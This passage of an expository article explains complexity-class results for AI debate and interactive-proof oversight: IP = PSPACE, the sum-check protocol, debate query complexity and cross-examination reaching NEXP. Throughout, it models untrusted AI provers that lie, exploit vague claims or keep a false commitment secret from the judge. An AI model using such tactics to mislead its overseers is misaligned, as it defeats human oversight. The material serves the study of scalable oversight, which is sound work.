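# Complexity-class limits on AI debate and interactive-proof oversight

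## Provers, judges and complexity classes

An interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak but trusted party decides whether to accept a claim by questioning a powerful party that it has no reason to trust. Computer scientists introduced the idea in the 1980s and then proved theorems about which questions such procedures can settle. AI safety researchers have since used these theorems in idealised models of human oversight, where the weak party is a person, the powerful party is an AI system, and the theorems describe which of the AI's claims the person can check. Much of this work concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

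The practical problem is called scalable oversight. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes it as the problem of correctly rewarding AI systems for intended behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a common example from earlier work on debate, in which developers train a language model to write long legal contracts. Only people can judge whether each passage is right, and paying someone to read a whole contract for each training label is too expensive. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and outputs a yes or no for each law the company may have broken.

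In those cases an expert with enough time could do the reading, but in mathematics there are now cases where even that is in doubt. After OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written results in October 2026, Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, remarked that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. Lean, a proof-checking program, had verified formal versions of some of the proofs. This settles whether the formal proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind.

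### Verifiers, provers and debaters

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but trusted verifier that a claim is true. The protocol is complete if an honest prover can get the verifier to accept any true claim. It is sound if a dishonest prover, whatever its strategy, has only a small probability of getting the verifier to accept a false claim.

A protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson has both properties. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, retells it with Merlin as prover and King Arthur as verifier. Merlin wants to convince Arthur that two large networks, G and H, differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Arthur secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and shows Merlin the result. Merlin must name the network Arthur started from.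 If G and H differ in structure, Merlin can always tell, which gives completeness. If they are the same network under different labels, the shuffled copy contains no information about which one Arthur picked, so Merlin can only guess, however powerful he is. He then passes k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is negligible after a hundred rounds. This guarantee holds only if Merlin cannot see Arthur's choice. Aaronson stresses this condition, and many other protocols also rest on some assumption about what the provers cannot do.

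In debate, two provers compete in a zero-sum game, and the verifier acts as judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner.

The running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches, the price of flights or the many other considerations that bear on the choice. This single line of argument can stand in for all of them only if each debater would have chosen a better one if it existed.

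The assumption of optimal play is that each prover uses the best possible strategy for the game. Debate depends on this assumption much more than an ordinary interactive proof does. Soundness protects Arthur from any Merlin, however skilled, without a second prover, whereas a debate protects the judge from a liar only if the other debater is good enough to expose the lie. Irving and his co-authors claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but they regard whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

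### The ladder of classes

The theorems use complexity classes to express how much a judge gains from hearing the arguments. A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems that programs can solve within a stated limit on some resource, such as time or memory, as the input grows. A "problem" here is an infinite family of questions, such as whether a Sudoku grid can be completed, asked for grids of every size. A single Sudoku puzzle is one question in that family.

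Complexity theory is concerned with how the number of steps grows as the input gets longer. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) defines worst-case running time as a function of n, the length of the input. It is the largest number of steps that any input of that length can require. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Searching through every string of n binary symbols takes 2ⁿ, and for n = 1000, Aaronson notes, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation before a computer finishes. Theorists call a running time polynomial if some fixed power of n bounds it, and by convention they treat polynomial time as efficient. The convention has some silly consequences, such as counting an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps as efficient, but it has matched practice well enough for the field to keep it.

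A complexity class therefore describes how the time or memory a problem needs grows with its size, not how hard one particular question is. A reader commenting on Hubinger (2020), *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, gives two examples. The first is satisfiability, the task of finding values that make a list of logical conditions, called clauses, true together. A person can solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is among the hardest in NP. The second is multiplying a trillion numbers together, which a person cannot do even though the problem is in P.

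Seven classes matter for debate and its relatives. In the table, n is again the length of the input.

| Class | Condition for membership | Everyday example | Computational example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A program solves the problem in polynomial time | Is the total on this bill right? | Is this written-out formal proof valid? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time | Can anyone complete this Sudoku? | Does this statement have a formal proof of at most n symbols? |
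| PSPACE | A program solves the problem in polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win at Go on an n-by-n board with a cap on the number of turns? | Are there more than k prime numbers below 2ⁿ? |
| EXP | A program solves the problem in exponential time | Can White force a win from this position at chess on an n-by-n board, with no limit on the length of the game? | Does this program stop within 2ⁿ steps? |
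| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof of at most exponential length that a program can check in exponential time | Can these patterned tiles cover a floor 2ⁿ tiles wide and 2ⁿ tiles long, with all edges matching? | Does this statement have a formal proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols? |
| R | Some program always stops with the right answer | Is this statement of school geometry true? | Does this program stop within 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on steps, with n twos in the tower? |
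| RE | Some program confirms every "yes" but may run forever on a "no" | Will this lost letter ever arrive? | Does this statement have a formal proof of any length? |

The question of whether a statement has a formal proof moves into higher classes in the table as the permitted length of the proof increases. Kurt Gödel saw the contrast between the bounded and unbounded versions in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses. David Hilbert had hoped for a mechanical procedure to decide every mathematical statement, but Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that none exists. If the question is only whether there is a proof of at most n symbols, a computer can try all the candidates, but this takes a long time. Whether a cleverer method could avoid the search is the question now known as P versus NP. If the length is unlimited, the computer can still try longer and longer candidates.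 It will find a proof if one exists, but will search forever if none does, as with other problems in RE but outside R.

Unlike the other classes, PSPACE limits memory instead of time. A program can reuse memory but not time. To count the primes below 2ⁿ, for example, a program can test the numbers one at a time, storing only the current number and a running total between tests. This takes exponentially many steps but only polynomial memory.

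Each class contains all those listed before it, but whether it is larger than the one just before it is often only conjectured. P is provably smaller than EXP, NP than NEXP, and R than RE. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, and Aaronson estimated in 2011 that proving P differs from PSPACE would be almost as great a breakthrough.

In November 2026, Aaronson (2026) put his credence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard NP problem takes exponential time to solve. He added a point back when AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Such separations matter for debate because if P equaled PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could in theory work out alone everything that a debate could tell them.

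### A human judge as a polynomial-time program

Irving and colleagues connect the ladder to AI training by replacing the human with a polynomial-time program H that takes a statement and outputs true or false. They assume the AI systems have unlimited computing power and ask which questions each way of using H can settle.

If H answers the question q alone, the answer is H(q), and the solvable problems are those in P. This corresponds to supervised learning, where a system learns to reproduce answers that people can already give. If an AI system supplies one argument x for H to check, the answer is yes when H(q, x) is true for some x, and the solvable problems are those in NP. Reinforcement learning from human preferences is similar. A human can recognise a good backflip by an unfamiliar robot even though no human can control the robot's body well enough to produce one.

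When a second AI system, Bob, joins the debate, he may reply to Alice's x with an objection y. Alice wins if she has an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y. In symbols this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", and each further statement in the debate adds another quantifier. Debate with any fixed number of statements corresponds to one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts from P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate corresponds to PSPACE itself.

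The game of Go helps explain the jump. A novice who sees one move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, cannot tell whether it is good. If a second copy of AlphaZero answers the move and the two play to the end, the novice only has to check that both sides followed the rules and count the score.

So a human who answers alone corresponds to P, one who checks a single written argument to NP, and one who judges a long debate to PSPACE. The three authors warn that these arguments are "analogies only". They do not expect any practical learning algorithm to achieve all of PSPACE, and whether H fairly represents what they call "fuzzy" humans is a separate question. They conclude only that, in principle, the human supervisor's weakness need not set the limit on what debate can teach an AI system.

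### Reaching a class, and stopping there

A protocol reaches a class if every problem in the class has a polynomial-time judging rule under which optimal play gives the right answer to every question in that problem. The judge may use one rule for Go and another for counting primes, but must settle on the rule before seeing the particular board or number. The main theorem of Irving et al. is that debate reaches PSPACE in this sense. Hubinger generalised the definition to other proposals for training AI systems, and speaks of a proposal "accessing" a class.

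*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines what it means for a debate to give the right answer. Prover 1 argues for yes and Prover 0 argues for no. On every input whose true answer is yes, Prover 1 must have a strategy that makes the judge output yes whatever Prover 0 writes, and Prover 0 must have the equivalent strategy on every input whose true answer is no. The definition doesn't guarantee that the honest prover, the one arguing for the true answer, will find its winning strategy, so optimal play must be assumed separately.

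The definition also doesn't require that the judge be able to confirm the answer. Hubinger explains that a protocol that reaches a class gives correct answers under optimal play, and the judge can trust them only if the judge knows that play was optimal. The novice at the end of the Go game knows who won. To conclude that the opening move was the best one, the novice must also believe that neither player could have done better later on. Hubinger adds, following the debate paper, that debate gets no further than NP without the assumption of optimal play, counting only what a polynomial-time human can verify. Debate's reach beyond NP, up to PSPACE, therefore depends on how well the debaters play.

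A proof that a protocol reaches a complexity class is a lower bound, so the protocol may be able to do more. All the proofs in Hubinger's post are of this kind. In one, he showed that a form of imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a human who can consult the model, reaches PSPACE. A follow-up post in July 2020 raised the bound to EXP without invalidating the earlier proof, and Hubinger marked his list as out of date.

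A ceiling is the converse claim that no polynomial-time judging rule lets the protocol settle a problem outside the class. The claim covers every possible rule, so exhibiting one good rule doesn't help prove it. With debates of polynomial length and polynomial-time judges, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE and none outside it, or as Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it, efficient debate equals PSPACE.

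Like the classes, a ceiling applies to whole problems. If the general problem of unlimited chess lies above the ceiling, a debate may well still settle a particular position on a large board, but the judge cannot have a single rule that works for every position.

So far the judge has been a program that anyone could in principle write down. Nobody can write down such a program for a person, so researchers also use a second model that represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers queries but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. An oracle can also represent an experiment or a database such as the web.

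Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, model an AI system's work in this way, as a computation in which humans can judge each step. In the contract example, a query to the oracle would be asking a human expert whether a passage is right. The verifier's workload then includes the number of such queries as well as computing time, and a useful protocol must use far fewer queries than the contract has passages.

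## One prover or two debaters: why both stop at PSPACE

A judge who tosses coins and questions a single prover can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, and so can the judge of a debate. The same argument shows that neither can settle problems outside PSPACE. The two need quite different protocols to settle every problem in PSPACE, because a debate relies on an opponent to expose a false claim, while a judge facing one prover has to rely on algebra.

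### Walking the game tree

Suppose Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, and they take turns. All the debates they could have form a tree. Its root is the empty debate, each branch adds one possible statement, and each leaf is a finished debate, for which the judge's program outputs yes or no. Working back from the leaves to the root shows who wins under optimal play. When Alice speaks next, she can win if at least one of her possible statements leads to a position she can win. When Bob speaks next, she can win only if all of his possible statements lead to such a position.

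With ten statements of 100 bits each, the tree has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves. But a program can explore it one branch at a time, overwriting each finished branch with the next. It stores only the current debate and, for each statement in it, a short note on how the alternatives have turned out so far. In this example, that takes little more than 1,000 bits, plus the memory the judge's program uses. The search takes exponential time, but PSPACE sets no limit on time. So a program with polynomial memory can work out the result of any such debate without the debate taking place, and debate stays within PSPACE under any polynomial-time judging rule.

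With one prover, the judge's coin tosses take Bob's place. At the prover's turns, the program picks the reply that gives the highest probability of acceptance, and at the judge's turns it averages over the possible coin tosses. Christos Papadimitriou called such contests games against nature, because the second player moves at random. The value at the root is the highest probability of acceptance any prover can achieve. It is high if the claim is true and low if the claim is false, so computing it shows whether the claim is true. Jain, Ji and colleagues note in *QIP = PSPACE* (2009) that theorists generally credit this argument to a 1986 manuscript by Paul Feldman.

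The argument that debate stops at PSPACE assumes that both debaters see everything that has happened so far. If the judge can talk to each debater in private, a debater must act the same way in all positions it cannot tell apart. Its best statement in one position then depends on what happens in the others, so the program can no longer evaluate each branch separately. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in the 1990s that competing provers without full information reach exactly EXP, as *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) recounts. With only two turns, the same kind of game falls back to PSPACE.

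### A formula as a debate

Debate can solve every problem in PSPACE if it can solve one that all the others reduce to. The standard choice is deciding whether a quantified formula is true. Each variable in the formula is either 0 (false) or 1 (true) and is bound by "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀).

Such a formula can be read as a game. Alice picks the values of the ∃ variables and Bob picks those of the ∀ variables, in the order the variables appear. The judge then substitutes the values into the formula, and Alice wins if the result is true. In ∀x ∃y (x ≠ y), Bob picks x and Alice can always win by picking the opposite value, so the formula is true. In ∃y ∀x (x ≠ y), Alice picks first and Bob can win by copying her choice, so the formula is false. In general, the formula is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy, which follows almost directly from the definitions of the two quantifiers.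 *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) notes that Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer showed that games of this kind, in which both players see every move, can decide any problem in PSPACE. They showed this long before anyone proposed debate for AI.

The remaining step is to turn any computation in polynomial memory into such a game. The computation may run for 2ⁿ steps, far too many to show the judge, but the contents of its memory at any moment are short. Alice claims that the program answers yes and writes down what its memory holds halfway through. Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, Bob again picks a half, and after n rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Alice's midpoints are the ∃ variables and Bob's choices are the ∀ variables. Irving and colleagues point out that the method works only for deterministic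 processes.

The same halving works for counting primes. There are six primes below 16. Suppose Alice claims seven. She must say how many lie below 8 and how many from 8 to 15, and her two figures must add up to seven. The true figures are four and two, so at least one of hers is wrong. If she says four and three, Bob picks the upper half, and she has to divide three primes between 8–11 and 12–15, which contain one each. After four splits she is making a false claim about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. For the primes below 2ⁿ, the debate takes n splits, whereas the fastest known method of counting them directly takes about 2 to the power n/2 steps, according to Irving and colleagues.

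At every split, a false total forces Alice to make a false claim about at least one of the halves. Bob has to know which one, which is why the argument assumes optimal play. If he even once picks a half for which Alice's claim is true, she can tell the truth from then on and win.

### What each extra round adds

Each statement in a debate adds one quantifier. Level n of the polynomial hierarchy is defined as the set of problems that can be written with n alternating quantifiers, starting with ∃, in front of a polynomial-time program. A debate of n statements in which Alice speaks first can therefore decide exactly the problems in level n. For example, deciding whether a logical formula has a shorter equivalent is a level 2 problem. Alice writes down a shorter formula, and Bob looks for values of the variables for which the two formulas have different truth values.

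Most theorists expect each level of the hierarchy to be larger than the one below, in which case each further statement lets the judge settle new problems. With a single prover and ordinary messages, however, any fixed number of messages from two upwards gives the same class, AM, which lies within the second level. One prover reaches PSPACE only if the number of messages can grow with the length of the question.

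### The sum-check protocol

Without Bob, the judge in the prime-counting example could pick a half at random at each split. But if Alice puts her false claim in only one half each time, the judge has one chance in 2ⁿ of following it to the end. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the sum-check protocol around 1990, which avoids this problem by turning the question into one about polynomials. A false claim about polynomials is false at almost every point, so a random check almost always catches it.

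The judge begins by translating logic into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These expressions agree with the logical ones when the variables are 0 or 1, but they are also defined for all other numbers. To keep the numbers small, everyone calculates modulo a prime. Modulo 101, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 100 and then start again at 0. The protocol depends on the fact that two different single-variable polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points.

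Let g(x, y) = x + y − xy, the arithmetic version of "x or y". Its values at the four 0/1 inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1. They sum to 3, the number of ways to make "x or y" true. The prover is trying to convince the judge that the sum is 3, and their exchange, with arithmetic modulo 101, goes as follows.

1. The prover leaves the first variable open as X, adds up over the second, and sends g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 1. The judge checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 2 = 3.
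2. The judge picks a random number, say 5, and sends it to the prover. Since X + 1 is 6 at X = 5, the prover is now committed to the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
3. The prover leaves the second variable open and sends g(5, X) = 5 − 4X. The judge checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6: 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The judge picks another random number, say 7. At X = 7 the polynomial gives 5 − 28 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101. The judge computes g(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 directly, also gets 78, and accepts.

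Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. It can't send X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 3. It has to send another polynomial of degree at most one, say 2X + 1, whose values 1 and 3 add up to 4. This agrees with X + 1 only at X = 0. If the judge picks 0, the prover escapes, since it can tell the truth from then on. With the challenge 5, the prover is committed to 11 when the true value is 6, so it must send another false polynomial, such as X + 5. At the next challenge, 7, this polynomial gives 12, but the judge computes the true value, 78, and rejects the claim.

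In each of the two rounds, at most one of the 101 possible random numbers lets a cheating prover escape detection. Its overall chance of escape is therefore at most 1 − (100/101)², or about 1.97%. The general bound in Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, is the sum of the degrees in each variable divided by the number of available values, which here is 2/101, or about 1.98%. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof of a slightly looser bound, which multiplies the number of variables by the total degree and gives 4/101 here. With a prime near a billion instead of 101, the chance of escape falls to about two in a billion. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, but the judge needs only 100 rounds.

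Unlike Arthur, who has to hide which network he started from, the judge here can reveal every random number, but only after the prover has sent the polynomial that the number will test. A prover who knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5 could cheat by claiming a sum of 4 and sending 57X + 24. Its values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 81, which add up to 4 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is 6, the true value. The prover could then finish honestly and win. If the judge used no random numbers at all, the prover could predict the whole conversation and send it as one written proof, so the protocol would reach only NP. A debate doesn't need random numbers because Bob's choices replace them.

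In the last step, the judge must evaluate g at (5, 7), even though "5 or 7" has no logical meaning. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) lists being able to evaluate the polynomial at such a random point as one of the conditions for running the protocol. The judge can do it here because g has an explicit formula. A person who can say whether a passage in a contract is right has no formula to extend to inputs that aren't real passages, so sum-check does not work for a judge whose standard is human opinion.

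### From counting to all of PSPACE

So far the protocol only counts the inputs that make a formula true. Adi Shamir extended it to quantified formulas, and hence to all of PSPACE, and Alexander Shen simplified the proof. "For every x" holds if the statement is true at both x = 0 and x = 1, so it becomes the product p(0)p(1). "There is an x" becomes p(0) + p(1) − p(0)p(1). The judge now checks the expression that matches the quantifier instead of a sum.

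Multiplying p(0) by p(1) can double the degree in each remaining variable, so after 50 quantifiers the degree could reach 2⁵⁰. The prover could not write down such a polynomial, and the rule that two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points would be useless. Because x² = x when x is 0 or 1, replacing every higher power of a variable with its first power keeps the degree low without changing any value that matters to the logic. In an example from *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023), reducing the powers of x turns x²y + 3xy² − 2x³y² + 4 into xy + 3xy² − 2xy² + 4.

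The reduction changes the polynomial's values at points other than 0 and 1, and the judge asks its questions at those other points. Each reduction therefore needs its own round, in which the judge checks that the prover's claims about the polynomial before and after the reduction are consistent. In the version in Liu's *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* (2026), the number of rounds grows with the square of the formula's length, and the prover's polynomials never exceed degree two. In any round, a false claim turns into a true one with probability at most 2/q, where q is the number of available values. Liu sets q at a little over eight times the number of rounds, which keeps the total chance of deceiving the judge below one in four. Ten repetitions bring it below one in a million.

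So IP, the class of problems a judge can settle by questioning one prover, equals PSPACE, and the judge needs no skilled opponent to expose a lie. But the judge must be able to do algebra on the criterion of truth, whereas a debate judge only applies it to ordinary cases. In both protocols, an honest prover may need far more than polynomial time to work out its messages.

### Quantum messages and stranger physics

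A judge with a quantum computer who exchanges quantum messages with the prover can check at least as much as a classical judge, because it can still run the ordinary protocol. The class QIP of quantum interactive proofs therefore contains PSPACE. An upper bound is harder to prove because there is no simple tree of messages to search. The prover's best chance of success is the solution to an optimisation problem over exponentially large matrices, and known methods for solving it gave only the bound EXP.

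Jain and colleagues lowered this bound to PSPACE by approximating the solution in parallel, with a circuit that is exponentially wide but only polynomially deep. A program with polynomial memory can evaluate such a circuit piece by piece, much as it explores a game tree one branch at a time. QIP therefore equals PSPACE, so quantum messages do not raise the limit for a single prover. *Toward a general theory of quantum games* shows that they do not raise it for competing provers without full information either, where the class is still exactly EXP.

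Interactive proofs need fewer messages when the messages are quantum. Alexei Kitaev and John Watrous proved in 2000 that three messages are enough for any quantum interactive proof. No fixed number of classical messages is enough for every classical interactive proof, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. *Two-message quantum interactive proofs are in PSPACE* (2009) showed that two quantum messages cannot take the judge beyond PSPACE. Liu proved in 2026 that two are enough to reach PSPACE, which had been an open question, and used large language models at every stage of the work.

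In Liu's protocol, the judge prepares many entangled pairs of particles and sends the prover one particle from each pair, and the prover sends a single reply. The proof takes the sum-check protocol for quantified formulas and joins its rounds into a circle, so that the last round leads back to the opening claim that the formula is true. A short randomised program, the sampler, moves claims from one round to the next. If the formula is true, honest claims can keep going round the circle indefinitely, and some input makes the sampler's output uniform. If the formula is false, the circle leads back to a false opening claim, and the output is measurably uneven for every input. The entangled particles let the judge test for uniformity in one exchange instead of going through the rounds in turn.

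In *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE*, Bharti (2026) asks how much of this depends on physics. The paper covers a wide family of possible physical theories, including ordinary probability, quantum theory and invented theories in which distant systems are more strongly correlated than quantum theory allows. Bharti makes four standard assumptions, including that a computer can calculate the numbers that describe the judge's operations.

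If the judge and the prover exchange only ordinary messages, the class is exactly PSPACE in every such theory. Whatever exotic systems the prover owns, it gives each answer with some probability that depends on the conversation so far, and an ordinary prover could produce the same probabilities. The walk through the game tree therefore works as before. In one of Bharti's examples, the judge draws two random bits, keeps one and sends the other, and the prover has to reply with 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. The prover's chance of success is at most one half, whatever physics it uses.

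A second theorem covers judges with quantum computers who exchange quantum messages with the prover. With such a judge, a prover from any theory that includes quantum theory has exactly the same best chance of acceptance as a quantum prover. This holds for any number of messages, so Liu's two-message protocol is also sound against these stronger provers.

The PSPACE limit fails only when the messages themselves can be systems that are neither classical nor quantum. Bharti adds one such system to quantum theory, and its possible states form a triangle. The judge can make a measurement on this system that gives 1 with probability at most v, a fixed number that determines the triangle's shape. An honest prover sends many copies of the state at one corner, where the probability is exactly v, and the judge estimates v by counting the 1s. If no program can compute v, for instance because its digits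 record which computer programs eventually stop, the judge can solve a problem outside R.

This prover contributes no reasoning. It sends copies of the same state whatever the question, and the answer comes from a number Bharti wrote into the laws of the imaginary world. The theory can exceed PSPACE even with a computable v if computing v takes long enough, but if a program can approximate v quickly, the class is PSPACE again. This doesn't help a human overseer, who reads text. Text is an ordinary message, so under Bharti's assumptions a polynomial-time judge who reads what a single prover writes stays at PSPACE whatever hardware the prover runs on.

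### How much of a debate the judge must read

A debate of polynomial length may still be much too long for a person to read, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how many bits the judge reads. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f of n bits as the smallest number ℓ for which some debate gives the right answer under optimal play while the judge reads at most ℓ bits. This count includes bits of both the input and the debaters' statements, and the judge may choose each bit based on those already read. The definition does not limit the length of the debate or the debaters' computing power.

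Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a file of a million bits contains an even number of ones. Alice claims it does and records, for each position in the file, whether the number of ones up to that point is odd or even. Bob names one place where he claims her record is wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads 23 bits in total: those 20, Alice's entry before that place, the file's bit there, and Alice's entry after it. If the later entry doesn't follow from the earlier one and the bit, Bob wins. He also wins if he can show that Alice's last entry is "odd".

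The judge cannot do much better. A judge who reads at most ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 different positions across all the ways the reading could go. The answer here depends on every bit of the file, so the judge must be able to reach any of the million, which takes at least 20 reads. For any function that depends on all its n bits, the minimum is log₂ n. Randomness hardly helps, since a randomised judge who may err a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3.

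The same method works for any computation made of s elementary logical steps, or gates. Alice writes down the result of every gate, Bob points to one, and the judge reads at most log s + 3 bits. For a problem in PSPACE, s could be exponential, so Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length. Alice then writes out the computation the judge would have run to decide who won, and Bob points to one gate in it. That computation has only polynomially many steps, so the judge reads O(log n) bits and doesn't have to run it.

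Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, so the functions with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the program an advice string of polynomial length, which is the same for all inputs of a given length and need not be computable. The advice is necessary because the definition of query complexity allows an unrelated judging rule for each n. The converse holds because a judge who reads O(log n) bits has only polynomially many places it could ever read. The debaters can leave out every round the judge would never read, which shortens the debate to polynomial length, and the advice can describe the judge in a table of polynomial size. Allowing debates of exponential length therefore doesn't help a judge who reads so few bits.

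*Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) credits Anne Condon and co-authors with beginning the study of judges who toss coins and look up chosen places in a debate. The newer result adds an exact count of the bits the judge reads, including bits of the input.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is somewhat too low, because 20 is the lower bound and the constant in front of log n depends on the judge's program. If that program uses n² gates, their method needs 43 bits, and with n³ gates it needs 63. These numbers are still tiny, but they count only what the judge reads. In the n³ case, Alice has to write out a record with up to 10¹⁸ entries, and Bob has to find the one that is wrong. The three bits that the judge compares at the end concern a single logical step,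 which anyone could check, whereas a step in a real argument may call for judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the number of queries changes when the debaters have limited computing power and some of the queries go to a human.

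## Cross-examination, isolated provers and entangled provers: reaching EXP, NEXP and RE

In the halving debate, Alice writes down what a program's memory holds at the midpoint of its run, so the method works only if the memory is small. A program that runs for 2ⁿ steps may fill up to 2ⁿ places in memory. Alice then has room only for a vague description, so Bob cannot hold her to a specific claim. The protocols that get beyond PSPACE all handle this in roughly the same way. A prover commits to an object too large to write down, such as the complete history of a long computation, and someone asks about small pieces of it and checks whether they fit together.

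### Questioning copies of a debater

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, an account of debate research at OpenAI, describe how vague claims help a liar. In one of their examples, Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She gets to five by counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob objects that only 7 lies between 5 and 10, Alice replies that she meant to include 5. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she replies that she meant to leave it out of that range.

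Here Bob could ask what "between" means before choosing his objection. A long argument may contain more ambiguity than the debaters can clear up in a transcript the judge has time to read. The midpoint of a long computation is an extreme case. After a few rounds of halving, Alice's descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Exponentially many readings of the middle may fit some reading of the start, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the end, even if no reading of the middle fits both. Bob cannot tell which half to dispute, because Alice can decide what she meant after he has chosen.

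Cross-examination removes this freedom. Bob may question a copy of Alice from the moment she made the claim, before she knew how he would attack it. If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, Bob objects that Alice has counted 5 twice. If it says that 5 is excluded, he objects to the count of two. If Alice later gives a different meaning, he shows the judge both answers. Barnes and colleagues' rules limit each question and each answer to 200 characters, and let a debater ask about ten times and choose which answer to show. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on it until someone quotes from it.

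Language models, unlike human debaters, are easy to copy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that developers can run several copies of a model, or query the same model after deleting the earlier messages from its context.

### Why cross-examination reaches NEXP

Cross-examination reaches NEXP if it can settle one problem to which every other problem in NEXP reduces, such as succinct satisfiability. Ordinary satisfiability asks whether some assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables makes every clause in a written list true. The succinct version asks the same question, but there may be 2ⁿ clauses and 2ⁿ variables, and the judge receives only a short program that outputs any clause when given its number. With n = 100, a full assignment has about 10³⁰ entries, too many for Alice to show the judge.

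1. Alice claims that a satisfying assignment exists. To win, she needs to have a particular one in mind from the start.
2. Bob gives the number of a clause that he says is false under her assignment. The judge runs the short program to see which variables the clause contains. There are at most three.
3. The judge asks a fresh copy of Alice for the value of each variable. A copy knows the original problem and the name of one variable, but not which clause Bob has picked or what the other copies have answered.
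4. The judge puts the values into the clause. If the clause is false, Bob wins. He also wins if he can show that two copies gave different values for the same variable. Otherwise Alice wins.

If a satisfying assignment exists, all the copies can answer from the same one, for example the first in numerical order. Every clause is then true and no two copies disagree, so Alice wins whatever Bob does.

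If no satisfying assignment exists, each copy of Alice can still base its answer only on the name of the variable, so the answers together form a fixed table with one value per variable. That table must make at least one clause false, and Alice loses when Bob names that clause.

Alice could also have her copies answer at random. Bob then takes the likelier answer for each variable, finds a clause that those answers make false, and asks about it repeatedly. Each of the three copies gives the likelier answer at least half the time, so each attempt exposes a false clause with probability at least 1/8. After a hundred attempts, Alice's chance of going undetected is below two in a million.

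Every assignment of the variables x and y makes exactly one of the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" false. An Alice who remembers the conversation can still avoid being caught. If Bob names the last clause, she answers x = 1 and y = 0, which makes it true. If he names the third, she answers x = 1 and y = 1. A copy of Alice that hears only "what is y?" cannot adapt its answer to the clause. If the copies always answer x = 1 and y = 1, Bob names the last clause and wins. If some copies say y = 0 and others y = 1, he shows the judge the contradictory answers.

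The judge can use the same rule with the debaters' roles swapped, so that Bob commits to an assignment and Alice looks for the flaw. Cross-examination therefore also settles problems in which every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has an exponentially long proof. Most theorists don't expect NEXP to contain all of these problems, so cross-examination can probably settle some problems outside NEXP.

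### What Bob has to know about Alice

The proof assumes that Bob knows how Alice's copies would answer. A cheating Alice would want her copies to share one false assignment and keep it secret from Bob. With 10³⁰ variables, Bob could question copies for years and learn almost nothing about the assignment. If it made only one clause false, he would have almost no chance of naming that clause.

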